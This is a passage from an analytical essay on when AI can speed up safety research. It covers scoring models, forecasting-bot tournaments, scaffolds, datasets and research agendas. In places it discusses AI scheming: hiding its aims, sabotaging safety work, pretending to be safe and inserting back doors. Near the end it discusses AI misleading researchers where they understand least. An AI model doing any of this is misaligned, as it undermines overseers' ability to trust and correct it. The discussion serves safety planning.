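| What makes an area easier to speed up | Weight | Safety | Capabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear, quick feedback on success | 2.5 | 3.4 | 7.5 |
| Limited by labour more than by computing power | 2.5 | 8.1 | 4.5 |
| More engineering than insight | 1.5 | 4.9 | 7.1 |
| Short tasks | 1.0 | 5.5 | 5.6 |
| Strong incentive for AI companies | 0.5 | 4.0 | 9.1 |
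| Little risk that AI sabotages the work | 0.4 | 1.2 | 8.6 |
| Plenty of data to learn from | 0.2 | 3.3 | 6.8 |

Feedback accounts for most of the gap between the safety and capabilities averages. A capabilities researcher can often see at once whether a model trains faster or scores higher, while an alignment theorist may not know for years whether an idea was any good. Without this factor, the averages would be nearly equal, at 5.94 for safety and 6.02 for capabilities. Safety research has a large advantage in being limited by labour, but the weight on that factor would have to more than double for safety to catch up.

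Jan says his uncertainty is high, including about the ratings and the weights, and asks readers to take the conclusions lightly. The model leaves out how far people can divide the work in each area, which steps will still need a person, what partial automation achieves and whether researchers will move between areas. He also notes that a big enough advance in AI might speed up everything at nearly the same time, in which case the order would hardly matter.

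### The objections

One commenter objected to how Jan treated scheming, in which an AI hides its real aims and might deliberately do bad safety research. Nobody knows whether AI at that level will scheme, so the commenter thought the forecast should have two peaks, one where safety research keeps up and one where capabilities research comes first. Jan agreed that a better model would separate these cases. He had halved the weight on scheming to allow for the uncertainty, and said that removing it would not change his conclusion. His figures support this, since capabilities research still leads by 0.94 points with scheming removed, compared with 1.24 in the published version and 1.51 with scheming at full weight.

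The same commenter thought that task length would come to favour safety much more than Jan's ratings suggest. Researchers who improve a model usually need to measure how capable it is. If a model can do most week-long tasks, testing it on tasks hard enough to be informative may take a week or longer. Capabilities researchers will then have to make their tests faster or find a quicker substitute. The most natural test of whether a model is only pretending to be safe would be to give it enough power to take over and see what it does. Safety researchers could never run that test, so they already rely on substitutes, many of which are short.

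When Jan asked whether this applied to all capabilities research, the commenter excluded efficiency work, which holds a model's abilities constant, and initial training, which researchers can judge by how well the model predicts text. The commenter also decided that the point belonged under feedback quality, where it would matter more because feedback has two and a half times the weight of task length. If feedback in the other three capabilities areas were no better than the safety average, capabilities research would still lead, but by about 0.6 points instead of 1.24.

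Another reader suggested adding a factor for work where quantity matters more than quality. A thousand mediocre examples of an AI inserting a back door into software could help people who work on control, even if they would fool only an amateur, while the same number of mediocre ideas for initial training would be of little use. Jan liked the suggestion and thought it also applied to tests for dangerous capabilities, but didn't think it changed the conclusion.

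Someone else pointed out that all five capabilities areas belong to the current way of building language models. Inventing the transformer, the design behind today's models, took the kind of taste and creativity that Jan associates more with safety research. If advanced AI requires another invention like that, capabilities research may be harder to speed up than his scores imply. Jan agreed that his forecast would then be much less relevant.

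### What the scores can establish

Some later evidence supports the weight Jan gives to feedback. Newsroom America reports that reinforcement learning has driven progress in coding and mathematics, where a computer can check the answer, and is harder to use for choices such as which research direction to pursue. But tests for dangerous capabilities and work on efficiency look less promising than their high scores suggest, given METR's poor opinion of AI-designed evaluations and the trouble OpenAI's agents have with code for running finished models. AI may well automate the routine parts of both areas first, but the model gives each area a single score, so it can't show this.

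Company incentives can also change faster than a fixed rating suggests. The staff weeks OpenAI documented on safety and alignment grew by 77% between January and September 2026, the largest absolute increase of any of its major research areas. Growth picked up after a July incident involving Hugging Face, a site where people share AI models. More staff time gives a company more reason to build agents for that work, though it doesn't automate anything by itself.

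Expert judgement of this kind helps show which assumptions a conclusion depends on. Anyone who disagrees with Jan about feedback can change that number and see how the conclusion changes. It also gives a moderate reason to expect capabilities research to speed up first, because Jan's conclusion holds under several plausible changes to his assumptions. But the four judgements from Jan and the three chatbots aren't independent, because the chatbots learned from much of the same text and one person chose the areas, factors and weights. Experts who forecast the overall pace of AI have recently underestimated it, and nobody yet knows whether they are any better at forecasting the order of automation.

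The scores also don't show how long the gap will be. A lead of 1.24 points could mean a month or five years, and the value of speeding up a safety tool depends heavily on which it is. In the timing model, with a correlation of 0.9 between the dates and a tool that has to be ready on the first day, a half-year speed-up has an 8.9% chance of mattering if the average gap is three months, 6.6% if it is two years, and about 0.9% if it is five years. So if capabilities research speeds up shortly before safety research, the case for accelerating safety tools is close to its strongest. If it speeds up many years before, the lateness objection is mostly right.

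## What measurements show about head starts and adoption delays

We have so far assumed a half-year speed-up. The actual speed-up depends on how much people can add to a model's performance and how soon a newer model without those additions catches up. Researchers have measured both, mostly with benchmarks and forecasting tournaments, and have tested how much safety research general models can already do. None of these studies measures how much a safety tool lowers the chance of a catastrophe, so they can inform only the dates in the timing model.

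### The size of a head start

A scaffold might raise one model's score on a maths test by ten points, and a web browser might raise another's score on a quiz by five. *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023) compares such gains by estimating how much more training compute a plain model would need to improve by the same amount. The *compute-equivalent gain* is C′/C, where C is the computing power used to train the original model and C′ is what a plain model would need to do as well as the improved one.

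Toolformer is a fairly small language model. Its developers gave it some extra training (fine-tuning) so that it could use a calculator, a search engine and three other tools. It then beat GPT-3 on tests of maths and factual knowledge. GPT-3 had taken about twenty times as much computing power to train, so the gain on those tests was equivalent to at least a twentyfold increase in computing power. Toolformer did not improve significantly on translation, although one of its five tools was a translator.

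Most of the techniques in the review had gains of more than five, and some had gains of more than twenty. Fine-tuning typically took less than 1% of the computing power of the original training, but some techniques needed a lot of computing power to run. An agent scaffold called LATS let GPT-3.5 beat GPT-4 on a programming test, a gain of more than ten, but used about 80 times as much computing power per answer. These models are now several generations old, so the figures may not apply to current ones.

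To convert a gain into time, we need to know how fast plain models improve. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, combined scores on 38 benchmarks to place 179 models on a single capability scale. They estimated that better algorithms cut the computing power needed to reach a given level about sixfold each year. At that rate, a gain of G is worth ln(G)/ln(6) years, or about 11 months for a fivefold gain and 20 months for a twentyfold one.

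This probably makes the head start look too long. Developers also use more computing power for each new generation, so plain models catch up faster than they would through better algorithms alone. On Ho's scale, the best models gained about 0.55 units a year, while better algorithms alone would have added about 0.3. A fivefold increase in computing power adds about 0.27 units, which the best plain models would gain in about 6 months. A twentyfold increase adds about 0.5 units, which would take them about 11 months.

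| Assumed progress of plain models | Fivefold gain | Twentyfold gain |
|---|---|---|
| Algorithms only, sixfold a year (central estimate) | 11 months | 20 months |
| Algorithms only, fourfold a year | 14 months | 26 months |
| Algorithms only, twentyfold a year | 6 months | 12 months |
| All progress at the frontier, long-run average | 6 months | 11 months |
| All progress at the frontier since April 2024 | 5 months | 9 months |

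The second and third rows come from different families of Llama models, which Ho and colleagues used to estimate how much extra computing power helps. With the margins of error, their estimates of yearly improvement range from none to fiftyfold. If the whole frontier now moves twice as fast as it did in 2024 and 2025, as METR estimated for Anthropic, the months in the last row halve, and a fivefold gain is worth a little over two months.

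The conversion leaves out a lot. Davidson and colleagues ran no experiments of their own, and the papers they drew on may have reported the benchmarks on which each technique did best. They found smaller gains in newer results for chain-of-thought prompting, which asks a model to reason step by step. They also expected diminishing returns from combining several techniques on one task, so a team can't multiply the gains together.

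There is no figure for most agent scaffolds, because models without them couldn't do the tasks at all. A head start measured in months is meaningless for these tools. Models without scaffolds catch up when they acquire the missing ability, and trends in computing power don't predict when that will happen.

### How long a lead in forecasting lasted

Among the safety tools that Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt list, forecasting systems have unusually good public data on their performance, because events settle the questions and anyone can enter a system. Metaculus has run tournaments for forecasting bots since 2024. The questions are about the near future, such as how many cars Tesla will deliver next quarter, so no model can have memorised the answers. Developers can build their bots however they like. Metaculus also enters its own bots, most of which simply give a model a news summary and one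 fixed prompt. A team of leading human forecasters, the Pros, answers some of the same questions.

The table combines results from Metaculus (2026), a synthesis of 11 analyses, with Metaculus' account of the spring 2026 tournament. In the last column, a negative score means that the Pros did better than the best bots.

| Tournament | Best of Metaculus' own bots | Bot team against Pro team |
|---|---|---|
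| Third quarter of 2024 | 4th, using GPT-4o | −11.3 |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | 6th, using o1-preview | −8.9 |
| First quarter of 2025 | 1st, using o1 | −17.7 |
| Second quarter of 2025 | 2nd, using o3 | −20.0 |
| Fall 2025 | 10th | no comparison |
| Spring 2026 | outside the top ten, using GPT-5.1 | −1.25 |

Until the middle of 2025, specialised bots had little or no lead over the best plain model. In early 2025, o1 with a single prompt beat them all. Bots in that period differed mainly in whether they used one of the best models, and many didn't. By the fall, 34 of the 39 developers who answered Metaculus' survey were using one, and the quality of the scaffold began to matter much more.

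That fall, the top five scaffolded bots beat their plain baseline by 5 to 11 points per question. Plain models were improving by about 0.9 points a month, so Metaculus estimated that good scaffolding was worth about nine months of progress. The 5 to 11 point range corresponds to roughly 6 to 12 months, which is close to what Ho's scale gives for gains of five to twenty.

In spring 2026 the bots scored nearly as well as the Pros, and the margin of error, from −4.87 to 2.37, included a tie. Averaging ten bots explains only part of this, since the best bot alone scored about −4.5 against the Pro team. Metaculus had extended a straight-line trend to project that plain bots would pass the Pros around June 2027, about 14 months after the spring tournament closed. That projection used a different comparison from the team scores, so 14 months is a rough estimate of the specialised bots' lead over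 plain bots.

ForecastBench, a benchmark run by the Forecasting Research Institute, compares AI systems with superforecasters on questions from prediction markets and databases. It uses the Brier score, the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome (1 if the event happens, 0 if it doesn't), so lower is better. The institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?* (October 2025) reported scores of 0.101 for the best plain model and 0.081 for superforecasters, with models improving by about 0.016 a year.

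Three months later, two very different systems were tied for second place behind the superforecasters. A pipeline built by the company Cassi splits a question into smaller ones, searches for news, collects forecasts from o3 and GPT-5, and has another model weigh the reasoning. xAI gave an early version of a newer model, Grok 4.20, its standard search and coding tools and averaged eight answers. Bastani, Kučinskas and Reynolds reported in *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters* that both systems beat the institute's own runs of o3 and GPT-5. Cassi's pipeline therefore outperformed the models it used, but a newer model with hardly any scaffolding had already matched it.

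Cassi kept refining the pipeline without changing its overall design. By July 2026 it had the top AI system on the main leaderboard, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*. The institute found no statistically significant difference in accuracy between the superforecasters and Cassi's system, or between the superforecasters and entries from xAI and Google DeepMind. But the superforecasters last made predictions for the benchmark in 2024, so the comparison relies on an extrapolation that becomes less reliable with time.

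Market questions also come with a price, which a system can copy. When Cassi's forecast differs a lot from the market's, a model reviews the forecast and may adjust it. This step improved the score by nearly 0.01, or about seven months of progress at the 2025 rate. In August, *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) found that no entry had clearly beaten the price it was given, though Cassi and the superforecasters came close. A government trying to learn whether a rival is hiding a data centre will probably have no market price, so part of the measured lead may not carry over to the questions that matter most for safety.

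How long a lead lasts seems to depend on whether developers keep moving their bot to newer models. If they leave it on its original model, newer plain models overtake it in about 6 to 12 months. The lead shrinks by 0.9 points a month until it is gone, whereas in the decay formula it halves at regular intervals. The bot may also get worse in absolute terms as its model's knowledge goes out of date. Metaculus cites a benchmark on which models lost about a fifth of their performance on true-or-false questions over four years for this reason. But if developers move the scaffold to each new model, the lead can last as long as scaffolding improves performance. The winners in fall 2025 ran GPT-5 and still beat plain GPT-5.

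Fine-tuning has mostly helped small models catch up. In the research Metaculus reviewed, it brought several small open models closer to the previous generation of closed models, but none matched the best models available. There may now be an exception. Lightning Rod, a company that trains models for forecasting, reported that one of its models had reached fourth place on ForecastBench by July 2026.

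This evidence is observational, and developers chose their own methods, so a scaffold's good results may partly reflect its developer's skill. The nine-month lead is also over a plain model, but a funder should care about the lead over the bots people would have built anyway, which may be much smaller. Some of the top ten bots took less than 40 hours to build, others took more than four months of full-time work, and development time had almost no correlation with score (0.08). If a hobbyist can build a leading bot in a week, the redundancy objection applies strongly to a charity that wants to pay for another one.

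### What general models already do for safety research

The redundancy objection also applies to the research assistant if general models already do its work.

In Chen and colleagues' experiment on ten faults, agents passed the best human idea after an average of 6.4 hours. Running five agents for that long, at about $4 an hour each, cost roughly $130 in model fees, less than a human participant was paid for one hour. The best methods also worked on a test the agents had never seen and on models up to 4.7 times as large. Results were about the same in the 30 runs that started from a researcher's idea and the 30 that didn't.

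Chen and colleagues also measured how much the scaffold contributed, which few studies of safety tools have done. On sycophancy, the habit of agreeing with the user, agents with a shared forum achieved 23.3% of the possible improvement, compared with 17.1% for agents without one. Removing the initial literature review reduced the improvement from 29.4% to 20.7% of what was possible. Taking away internet access made no detectable difference. Each comparison was a single run, but the results suggest that the forum and the literature review each supplied a quarter or more of the improvement, and that most of the rest came from the general model.

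Results from small models don't always carry over to large ones. In an earlier Anthropic experiment, nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 looked for ways to let a weak model train a stronger one. The Decoder's *Claude beat human researchers on an alignment task* reports that two people closed 23% of the gap between the weak model and the strong one's full ability in seven days. The copies closed 97% of it in five more days, for about $18,000. When Anthropic tried the best method on one of its production models, the improvement was too small to distinguish from noise.

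Chen and colleagues had more success by working directly on a large model. They gave Claude Sonnet 5 an early version of the stronger Claude Opus 4.8, from before most of its safety training. In about 60 hours, Sonnet 5 brought that version's score on a behavioural audit to 65%, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released. The audit covered only the same ten faults.

Each of these tasks came with a score that the agents could try to raise. Choosing what to study has no such score, so *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) used the judgement of experienced safety researchers. The researchers rated research proposals, discussed their disagreements in pairs and rated the proposals again. This left 92 pairs of proposals in which one was clearly preferable. The best model, Claude Fable 5, picked the researchers' favourite 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing and an estimated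 77% for another human researcher. The margin of error was about ten points, so almost no model clearly beat guessing. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, among the best models at general tasks, scored close to 50%.

Scaffolding has so far done little to improve AI agents' judgement about which experiments to run. In *rTaste* (2026), agents read a recent paper on language processing and proposed five cheap follow-up experiments. On average, teams of agents proposed no better experiments than a single agent. When an agent chose among its own five, there was no evidence that its choice was better than the first one it wrote down. *IdeaTaste* (2026) compared more than 90,000 AI proposals with the papers researchers published the following year. In a blind review, experts found that the AI proposals trailed the papers most in chance of success and least in presentation.

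Two other experiments tested AI on whole research projects. Owen and Bye (2026), in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, asked models to invent a training technique as good as one from a recent paper they had never seen. The best attempt achieved 15% of the human technique's gain, after thousands of dollars' worth of experiments. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, agents had six days to work on the central questions of two unpublished papers, and the papers' authors graded the results. The agents did all the engineering without help but made little progress on the questions. Both tests were small, covering only one technique and two papers. AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* leaves open how quickly better training and scaffolds might overcome the agents' lack of creativity and judgement.

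These results imply different default arrival dates for two kinds of safety-research assistant. An assistant that reduces the faults that good benchmarks can measure more or less exists already, and a new team could improve it only slightly. An assistant that can tell which research is worth doing is still some way off, so in principle there is more to speed up. But the tests give little reason to think a scaffold could supply that judgement, and a team may have to wait for better models or find a way to train it into them.

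### From a working tool to a tool in use

The default arrival date also includes the time people take to start using a tool, and benchmarks can hide that delay. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, note that AI's economic impact seems to be growing more slowly than its benchmark scores. They tested models on the regular work of Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, and held them to the same standards as its staff. In February a colleague had tried to hand his own tasks to AI, which failed all of them. By October the two leading models averaged 65% on a larger set of tasks. A model that does well on a benchmark may therefore still need months of improvement, or a lot of supervision, before an office can rely on it.

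People may be slow to adopt a tool even when it works. A plain bot with a leading model came fourth in the Metaculus tournament in the third quarter of 2024, and plain bots kept doing well in the next three quarters. But it took about a year, until fall 2025, for nearly all the developers in the survey to use a leading model. It took this long even though they were enthusiasts competing for cash and switching models is one of the easier changes to make to a bot.

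AI companies may adopt AI tools faster because they build the tools themselves. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* reports that the number of experiments per active experimenter at OpenAI reached a record in August 2026. This coincided with wider use of Codex, the company's coding agent, but also with more computing power, so the figure doesn't show how much the agent contributed. Adoption is likely to take longer in ordinary businesses and government departments than at OpenAI or among a group of bot developers, because of purchasing rules, secrecy and the need to assign responsibility for mistakes.

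People can benefit from a tool well before it outperforms them. Metaculus cites an experiment with 991 people in which an assistant based on GPT-4 Turbo, now a very old model, made their forecasts 24% to 28% more accurate. Officials who wait to adopt such assistants until AI beats the best human forecasters miss out on that improvement in the meantime.

In the timing model, slow adoption by officials can make it worth speeding up a tool that would otherwise look redundant. Suppose a forecasting tool becomes possible, on average, two years before the danger begins, with a correlation of 0.9 between the two dates, as before. If officials adopted it at once, it would be in time in 81% of cases without a speed-up, and a half-year speed-up would have a 5.4% chance of mattering. If they took two years to adopt it, it would be in time in only 50% of cases, and the speed-up's chance of mattering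 would rise to 8.8%.

If the tool becomes possible, on average, just as the danger begins, the same two-year delay cuts its chance of being in time from 50% to 19%. The chance that a half-year speed-up matters then falls from 8.8% to 6.6%, because the tool is usually too late even with the speed-up.

A team can gain the same half-year by shortening the adoption delay instead of writing the software sooner, for example by having officials test an early version while a better one is in development. Shortening the delay may be the only way to gain any time. If a department buys new software only in October, a tool ready in March reaches its staff no sooner than one ready in September.

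## Which tools keep their value if the timeline is wrong

How long a lead lasts and how soon people adopt a tool depend on the kind of tool. A team that distrusts its forecast can therefore look for work that would still be useful if the forecast is wrong.

Suppose a team starts in January 2027 and plans for a danger that begins in January 2030. The danger might instead begin in January 2028 or January 2035. The team needs to know how much of its expected value each kind of work would keep in either case. Any answer is partly a judgement, because much of the evidence comes from single examples.

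### Scaffolds for one generation of models

Anthropic built an agent for long tasks on Claude Sonnet 4.5, which tended to stop work too early as it neared the limit on how much text it could process at once. The engineers had the scaffold clear the text from time to time to prevent this. Claude Opus 4.5 didn't have the problem when they switched to it, and Anthropic's *Agent Harness Design* (2026) calls the resets "dead weight". Such a scaffold contains assumptions about what a model can't do, and it can hold back a stronger model once those assumptions are out of date.

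New models can make most of a scaffold unnecessary at once. Anthropic's *The new rules of context engineering for Claude 5 generation models* (2026) reports that the company cut more than 80% of the standing instructions in its coding tool, Claude Code, for its newest models, with no measurable loss on its coding tests. One of the old instructions was to write almost no comments in code, because older models often wrote wrong ones.

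A scaffold that took six months to build keeps most of its value if the danger comes in January 2028, because it will already be in use with models it suits. If the danger comes in 2035, the scaffold will probably have been useless for years. Metaculus estimates in *AI forecasting in 2026* that good forecasting scaffolds are worth about nine months of model progress, which is far too little to cover a five-year error.

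General improvements may last longer than fixes for one model's weakness. *Improving Environment-Agnostic Agents* (2026) compared two versions of an agent that differed only in a small prompt change that wasn't specific to any task. The changed version did better in all four tests on a set of puzzle games and in seven of eight comparisons on mazes, though it cost more to run and made little difference on ordinary computer tasks. The advantage remained with GPT-5.6 Sol, a much stronger model than those people first wrote scaffolds for.

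But even if scaffolds still help in 2035, they may not be the ones people wrote in 2027. In *AI4AI at Test-Time* (2026), GPT-5.4-mini wrote a scaffold for itself and raised its score on questions about other people's beliefs by 0.17 to 0.22. Scaffolds written by stronger models raised its score by as much as 0.31. If later models can write scaffolds for safety tools, the early ones will be redundant even where scaffolding is still useful. The experience of building the early scaffolds may be worth more by then than the scaffolds themselves, since people who have built one may improve the next model faster.

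### Datasets, records and tests

In the appendices to its essay on safety tools, Forethought recommends curating good datasets over improving scaffolds for particular models. A new model can make a scaffold irrelevant, either because the scaffold doesn't work with it or because the model performs well without it. A dataset's value depends on a weaker assumption, that developers will keep training or testing AI on examples, as they have for many generations of models.

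Tests can stay useful for years. In 2026, Chen and colleagues required their agents to preserve a model's general abilities while reducing faults such as deception, and they checked this with two tests from 2021 and one from 2023. When the agents trained a model against only one benchmark for a fault, the improvement didn't carry over to other tests. A new test of deception can therefore be useful even when several already exist.

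In *What's Important in "AI for Epistemics"?* (Forethought, 2024), Lukas Finnveden proposed two conditions for lasting work. (Epistemics here means how people find out what is true.) The work should address a problem that more computing power won't solve by default, and companies should not already have a huge incentive to do it. The first condition comes from what AI researchers call the bitter lesson, that methods that exploit more computing power have tended to beat methods that build in human knowledge.

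Finnveden thinks good benchmarks do fairly well on both counts. Developers may spend years trying to beat a benchmark, so it keeps leading to improvements long after it is finished. Governments and AI companies can also use it to see how good the systems have become. Finnveden also suggested having AI write forecasting questions and later look up the answers. More computing power makes that project more productive but tends to make a scaffold obsolete.

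ForecastBench can keep its value because, as Epoch AI points out, new events keep supplying questions whose answers no model has seen. But it needs upkeep. Its human forecasts date from 2024, and in July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute was planning a new round for the autumn, with superforecasters and new questions. If the institute had stopped work in 2024, the benchmark would be much less informative now.

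A benchmark that lasts can also keep developers working towards the wrong target. Good Judgment, which sells human forecasts and so has an interest in the matter, objects in *Not So Fast* that some of ForecastBench's market questions are really database questions, such as whether July 2026 would be the warmest July on record. The company's clients ask about new geopolitical situations for which there is little data. If a government's questions about AI are also of this kind, a system could top the leaderboard for eight years without becoming much more useful to that government.

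Tests are harder to write for subjects in which no event shows which answer is right. Anthropic uses a set of 407 multiple-choice questions on decision theory. Caspar Oesterheld, who has published in the field, wrote most of them from scratch, and a second specialist checked them all. Later AI would answer these questions very quickly, but someone first had to decide which answers were right.

Records of how people do research may be equally hard to replace. *Preparing for AI-assisted alignment research* proposed keeping safety researchers' drafts, code histories, screen recordings, meetings and running commentary on their work, so that models could learn to work as they do. It conceded that some of this would be too distracting. Good records also take experts' time. The researchers who judged proposals for Baig and colleagues agreed 53% of the time before discussing them. After discussion,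 they agreed 68% of the time, counting only the judgements they felt strongly confident about.

*TIGER* (2026) gives some evidence that AI judgements can't yet replace human ones. It trained copies of one model on ratings from different sources to predict which of two research ideas a particular person would prefer.

| Source of the ratings used in training | Correct predictions for researcher A | Correct predictions for researcher B |
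|---|---|---|
| The same researcher | 77% | 80% |
| The other researcher | 75% | 75% |
| Three AI models | 54% to 67% | 46% to 62% |

Two doctoral researchers can't represent a whole field, but each one's ratings helped predict the other's choices better than any AI model's ratings did. If later models learn this judgement from other data, the records will lose value.

Developers can run a new test on the day it comes out, but a dataset helps only after somebody has trained a model on it. If a team spends most of 2027 collecting data and the danger comes in January 2028, there may be no time to train a model on it. If the danger comes in 2035, both the test and the dataset keep much of their value as long as someone maintains them.

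*Expanding EA's AI builder community* responds to Forethought's advice with the question "datasets for what?" and identifies hardly any applications worth supporting wholeheartedly. The objection is fair, because a dataset that no developer wants is worthless on every timeline. A team should therefore know who would use its data before collecting any. Data with several possible users is safer. For example, researchers' notes could be used to train an assistant, test it or teach students.

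Designing ways for AI to generate its own training data may also be worthwhile. Forethought sees some chance that models will be able to learn a great deal from such a process before they can come up with it themselves.

### Interfaces, trust and institutions that are ready

In April 2026, Cotton-Barratt and Finnveden wrote that the main obstacle to tools for judgement had changed. Two years earlier, the models weren't good enough. By 2026, many useful tools were possible, but nobody had put in the work to build them. Forethought's *AI for AI for Epistemics* predicts that AI will do more and more of that work, until anyone willing to spend enough on computing power can have a strong tool quickly. It will still be difficult to get people to trust the right tools and to make sure the tools lead them towards the truth.

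Developers can check a forecasting tool against events, but they can't test a tool that clarifies concepts this way, and people are poor judges of whether an explanation has made something clearer or just feels satisfying. If developers train the tool on what users like, it may become very good at persuasion. Human experts could judge better, but their time will look more and more expensive as AI does the rest of the work cheaply.

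Some parts of a tool keep their value longer than others. An interface built in 2027 is useful in 2028, but by 2035 an AI could probably make a better one in an afternoon. Trust grows slowly, and extra computing power can't produce it. In Forethought's *Project ideas* (2024), Finnveden's model for building trust is GiveWell, a charity recommender that many people trust because it publishes its research thoroughly. A forecasting service that began publishing in January 2027 would have one year of results by January 2028, which might persuade a few officials. By 2035 it would have eight years of results, and its early start might give it a nearly permanent advantage over rivals.

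Finnveden gives another reason to start early. Nobody knows yet which side AI analysis will support in most political controversies, so opponents might agree in advance that a certain method is reliable. Once the method's results contradict one side, that side has a reason to reject it, and better software in 2035 won't restore the chance to agree in advance.

The same persistence can entrench a bad tool. Cotton-Barratt and Finnveden worry that a mediocre tool will win trust before better ones exist and then keep it, perhaps by recommending itself and criticising its rivals. Someone might also present a manipulative tool as a neutral adviser. The risk is greatest for tools that judge which claims are misinformation, since whoever controls a widely trusted one has enormous influence. Building such a tool well now takes editorial judgement, which responsible organisations tend to have more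 of. They will lose that advantage once computing power is enough to build one well.

They answer that some tool will come first anyway, and if everyone who worries about entrenchment holds back, someone who doesn't worry will get the early users. This is a good reason to go ahead if a team's tool is better than the one that would otherwise come first, but not if the team is rushing out a poor tool because it expects the danger in 2028. If the danger comes in 2035 instead, the poor tool will have had seven more years to spread, though people will also have had longer to notice its faults.

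Cotton-Barratt and Finnveden want tools whose workings outsiders can inspect, so that evidence has some chance of settling disputes about which tool deserves trust. They also suggest that well-meaning organisations with little money publish evaluations of other people's tools, which costs less than building their own. An evaluator can build up trust as a forecasting service does, without tying that trust to one piece of software.

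### Commitments of computing power

As AI takes over research, the progress of a safety tool will depend more on how much computing power people give it. Chen and colleagues paid about $4 an hour for an agent and $150 an hour for a human researcher. At those rates, a million dollars would buy 250,000 agent-hours or about 6,700 human hours, though the $4 doesn't include the chips the agents needed to train models on. We know that an agent-hour is worth anything like a human hour only for faults with good benchmarks.

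A commitment of computing power is flexible because nobody has to decide in 2027 how to use it. A company can use it to monitor the models it already has if the danger comes in 2028, or for methods nobody has thought of yet if the danger comes in 2035. A promised share of the company's computing power keeps its value better than particular chips or a fixed sum, because the share grows with the company. Particular chips will be nearly worthless after eight years, and a fixed sum may be tiny compared with what companies then spend.

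The main threat to the value of a promise is that the company may not keep it. A company that falls behind a rival in 2028 will have strong reasons to take the computing power back, and by 2035 the people who made the promise may have left. Forethought wants people to build support among company leaders and governments for spending on particular tools. Finnveden would also like forecasting projects to start inside AI companies, because outsiders may one day have much weaker models. In both cases, a group inside the company would have a reason to defend the commitment.

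Even a promise that is kept may do little good in 2028 if no one has projects ready. A company can't immediately use a thousand agents on safety unless it already has tests that measure their progress and people who can check the results.

### Unfinished research agendas

Vladimir_Nesov (2025), in *Short Timelines Don't Devalue Long Horizon Research*, argued that a theory people would need twenty years to complete may be useful even if the danger is two years away, because AI could finish the work. Once AI systems can do research, somebody has to decide what they should study. If people have already written down a promising line of work, they can tell the AI to continue it instead of relying more on the AI's own judgement. They can also direct the AI better if they already understand the subject, so even a hopelessly incomplete agenda has some use.

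This argument doesn't depend on long timelines being likely. Nesov applied it mainly to decision theory and the general theory of agents, since interpretability and control may have practical uses soon anyway.

John Wentworth's agenda is one example. *The Plan − 2025 Update* describes the aim as clearing up basic confusions about agency and abstraction, so that people can reliably read the concepts inside an AI. They would then find a concept that makes a good goal and redirect the AI's search towards it. The plan has changed little in several years. If the danger begins in January 2028 with the work half done, an AI could build on Wentworth's definitions and failed attempts.

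The evidence on whether AI needs such help is mixed. The AI proposals in *IdeaTaste* covered much the same tasks and methods as later human papers, but rarely the same concrete approaches. Experts thought least of the proposals whose ideas no human paper shared, which suggests that the models had found weaker directions rather than ones people had overlooked. So an agenda would probably add little if it only named a subject, but it might add a lot if it set out the next few steps.

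An AI may also read an agenda without following it. *Can Generalist Agents Automate Data Curation?* (2026) had an agent choose training data. When the agent received a list of strategies as optional guidance, the share of its attempts that tried a new family of methods rose from 27% to 43%, but its best result didn't improve. A strict procedure that made it adapt published papers raised the share to 67%. Strict procedures changed the results a good deal, for better or worse depending on their design.

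Chen and colleagues' agents did no better when they started from a researcher's idea, even when five agents each had a different one. But all the agents had read the human literature first, so the experiment doesn't show that they could have managed without human ideas. The experiment also used faults with clear scores, which Wentworth's questions don't have.

In the comments on *Short Timelines Don't Devalue Long Horizon Research*, Charbel-Raphaël accepted that half a paper on decision theory is better for a future AI than no paper, but guessed that short timelines still make such research about ten times less useful. It also takes time away from monitoring current models or working on policy. Charbel-Raphaël suspected, too, that theorists like the argument because it lets them carry on as before.

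Nobody has measured the factor of ten, but if it's about right, its effect depends on how likely the danger is to come early. Suppose early and late are equally likely, and an agenda keeps a tenth of its value if the danger comes early and all of it if the danger comes late. The agenda then keeps 55% of its value on average. For someone who is 95% sure that the danger will come early, it keeps less than 15%, so an hour of theory would have to be exceptionally productive to be worthwhile.

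Jurkovic objected that automated researchers will work only on what the leaders of AI companies choose, or on what AI systems choose if the leaders defer to them. An agenda those leaders don't respect may never receive any AI labour. Jurkovic concluded that human researchers should work on their credibility, try to agree on how their research would reduce the danger, and position themselves so that companies would hire them to supervise automated researchers.

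Wentworth replied that company leaders would hardly matter, because no company stays far ahead for long, and if any of them sells access to a model near the frontier, outsiders can use it for whatever they like. He thought researchers should therefore learn to use AI well and needn't persuade anyone. Lucas Teixeira doubted that this would last. Once AI can do research, companies may keep most of their computing power for their own projects, and outside safety work could fall behind even if it sped up. Wentworth answered that several companies have plenty of computing power and that selling it makes economic sense. He also doubted that computing power would limit safety research at all.

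Thane Ruthenis thought companies might withdraw their best models from sale, either to keep them from criminals or to earn more by using them in-house. If progress also sped up sharply, a 90-day delay might mean a gap as large as the one between GPT-2 and GPT-4. Ruthenis therefore wanted a trusted group to arrange early access with a company in advance. This seems right if the danger comes sooner than planned, since it would probably come through such an acceleration. Wentworth's reply is much stronger on a slow path to 2035.

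The remaining objection, raised by Charbel-Raphaël, is that handing AI a mistaken agenda could entrench the mistake. Charbel-Raphaël suggested that it might be better to give less but better guidance, perhaps about methods or how to check results. Anthropic's engineers saw something similar on a small scale when they found that examples of how to use a tool limited what the newest models tried.

Nesov's argument already contains part of the reply. A new agenda changes the mix of directions that people could hand to AI, and they can hand over several at once. Another commenter, Mis-Understandings, thought the most valuable things to pass on would be a way to verify an approach and information about whether it can work at all. Including these in an agenda gives the AI a way to discover that the agenda is wrong. It also helps if the next steps are experiments. Carlsmith expects people to be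 much better at checking experimental safety research than conceptual research, and would use automated experimental work to help automate the rest.

None of this addresses some commenters' doubts that the AI would be trustworthy. An AI trying to mislead people could do so most easily in the subjects they understand least, which are the ones Nesov had in mind. More human understanding would make the deception harder, which is some reason to continue the work, but a half-finished theory might not be enough.

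### Work that slow processes limit

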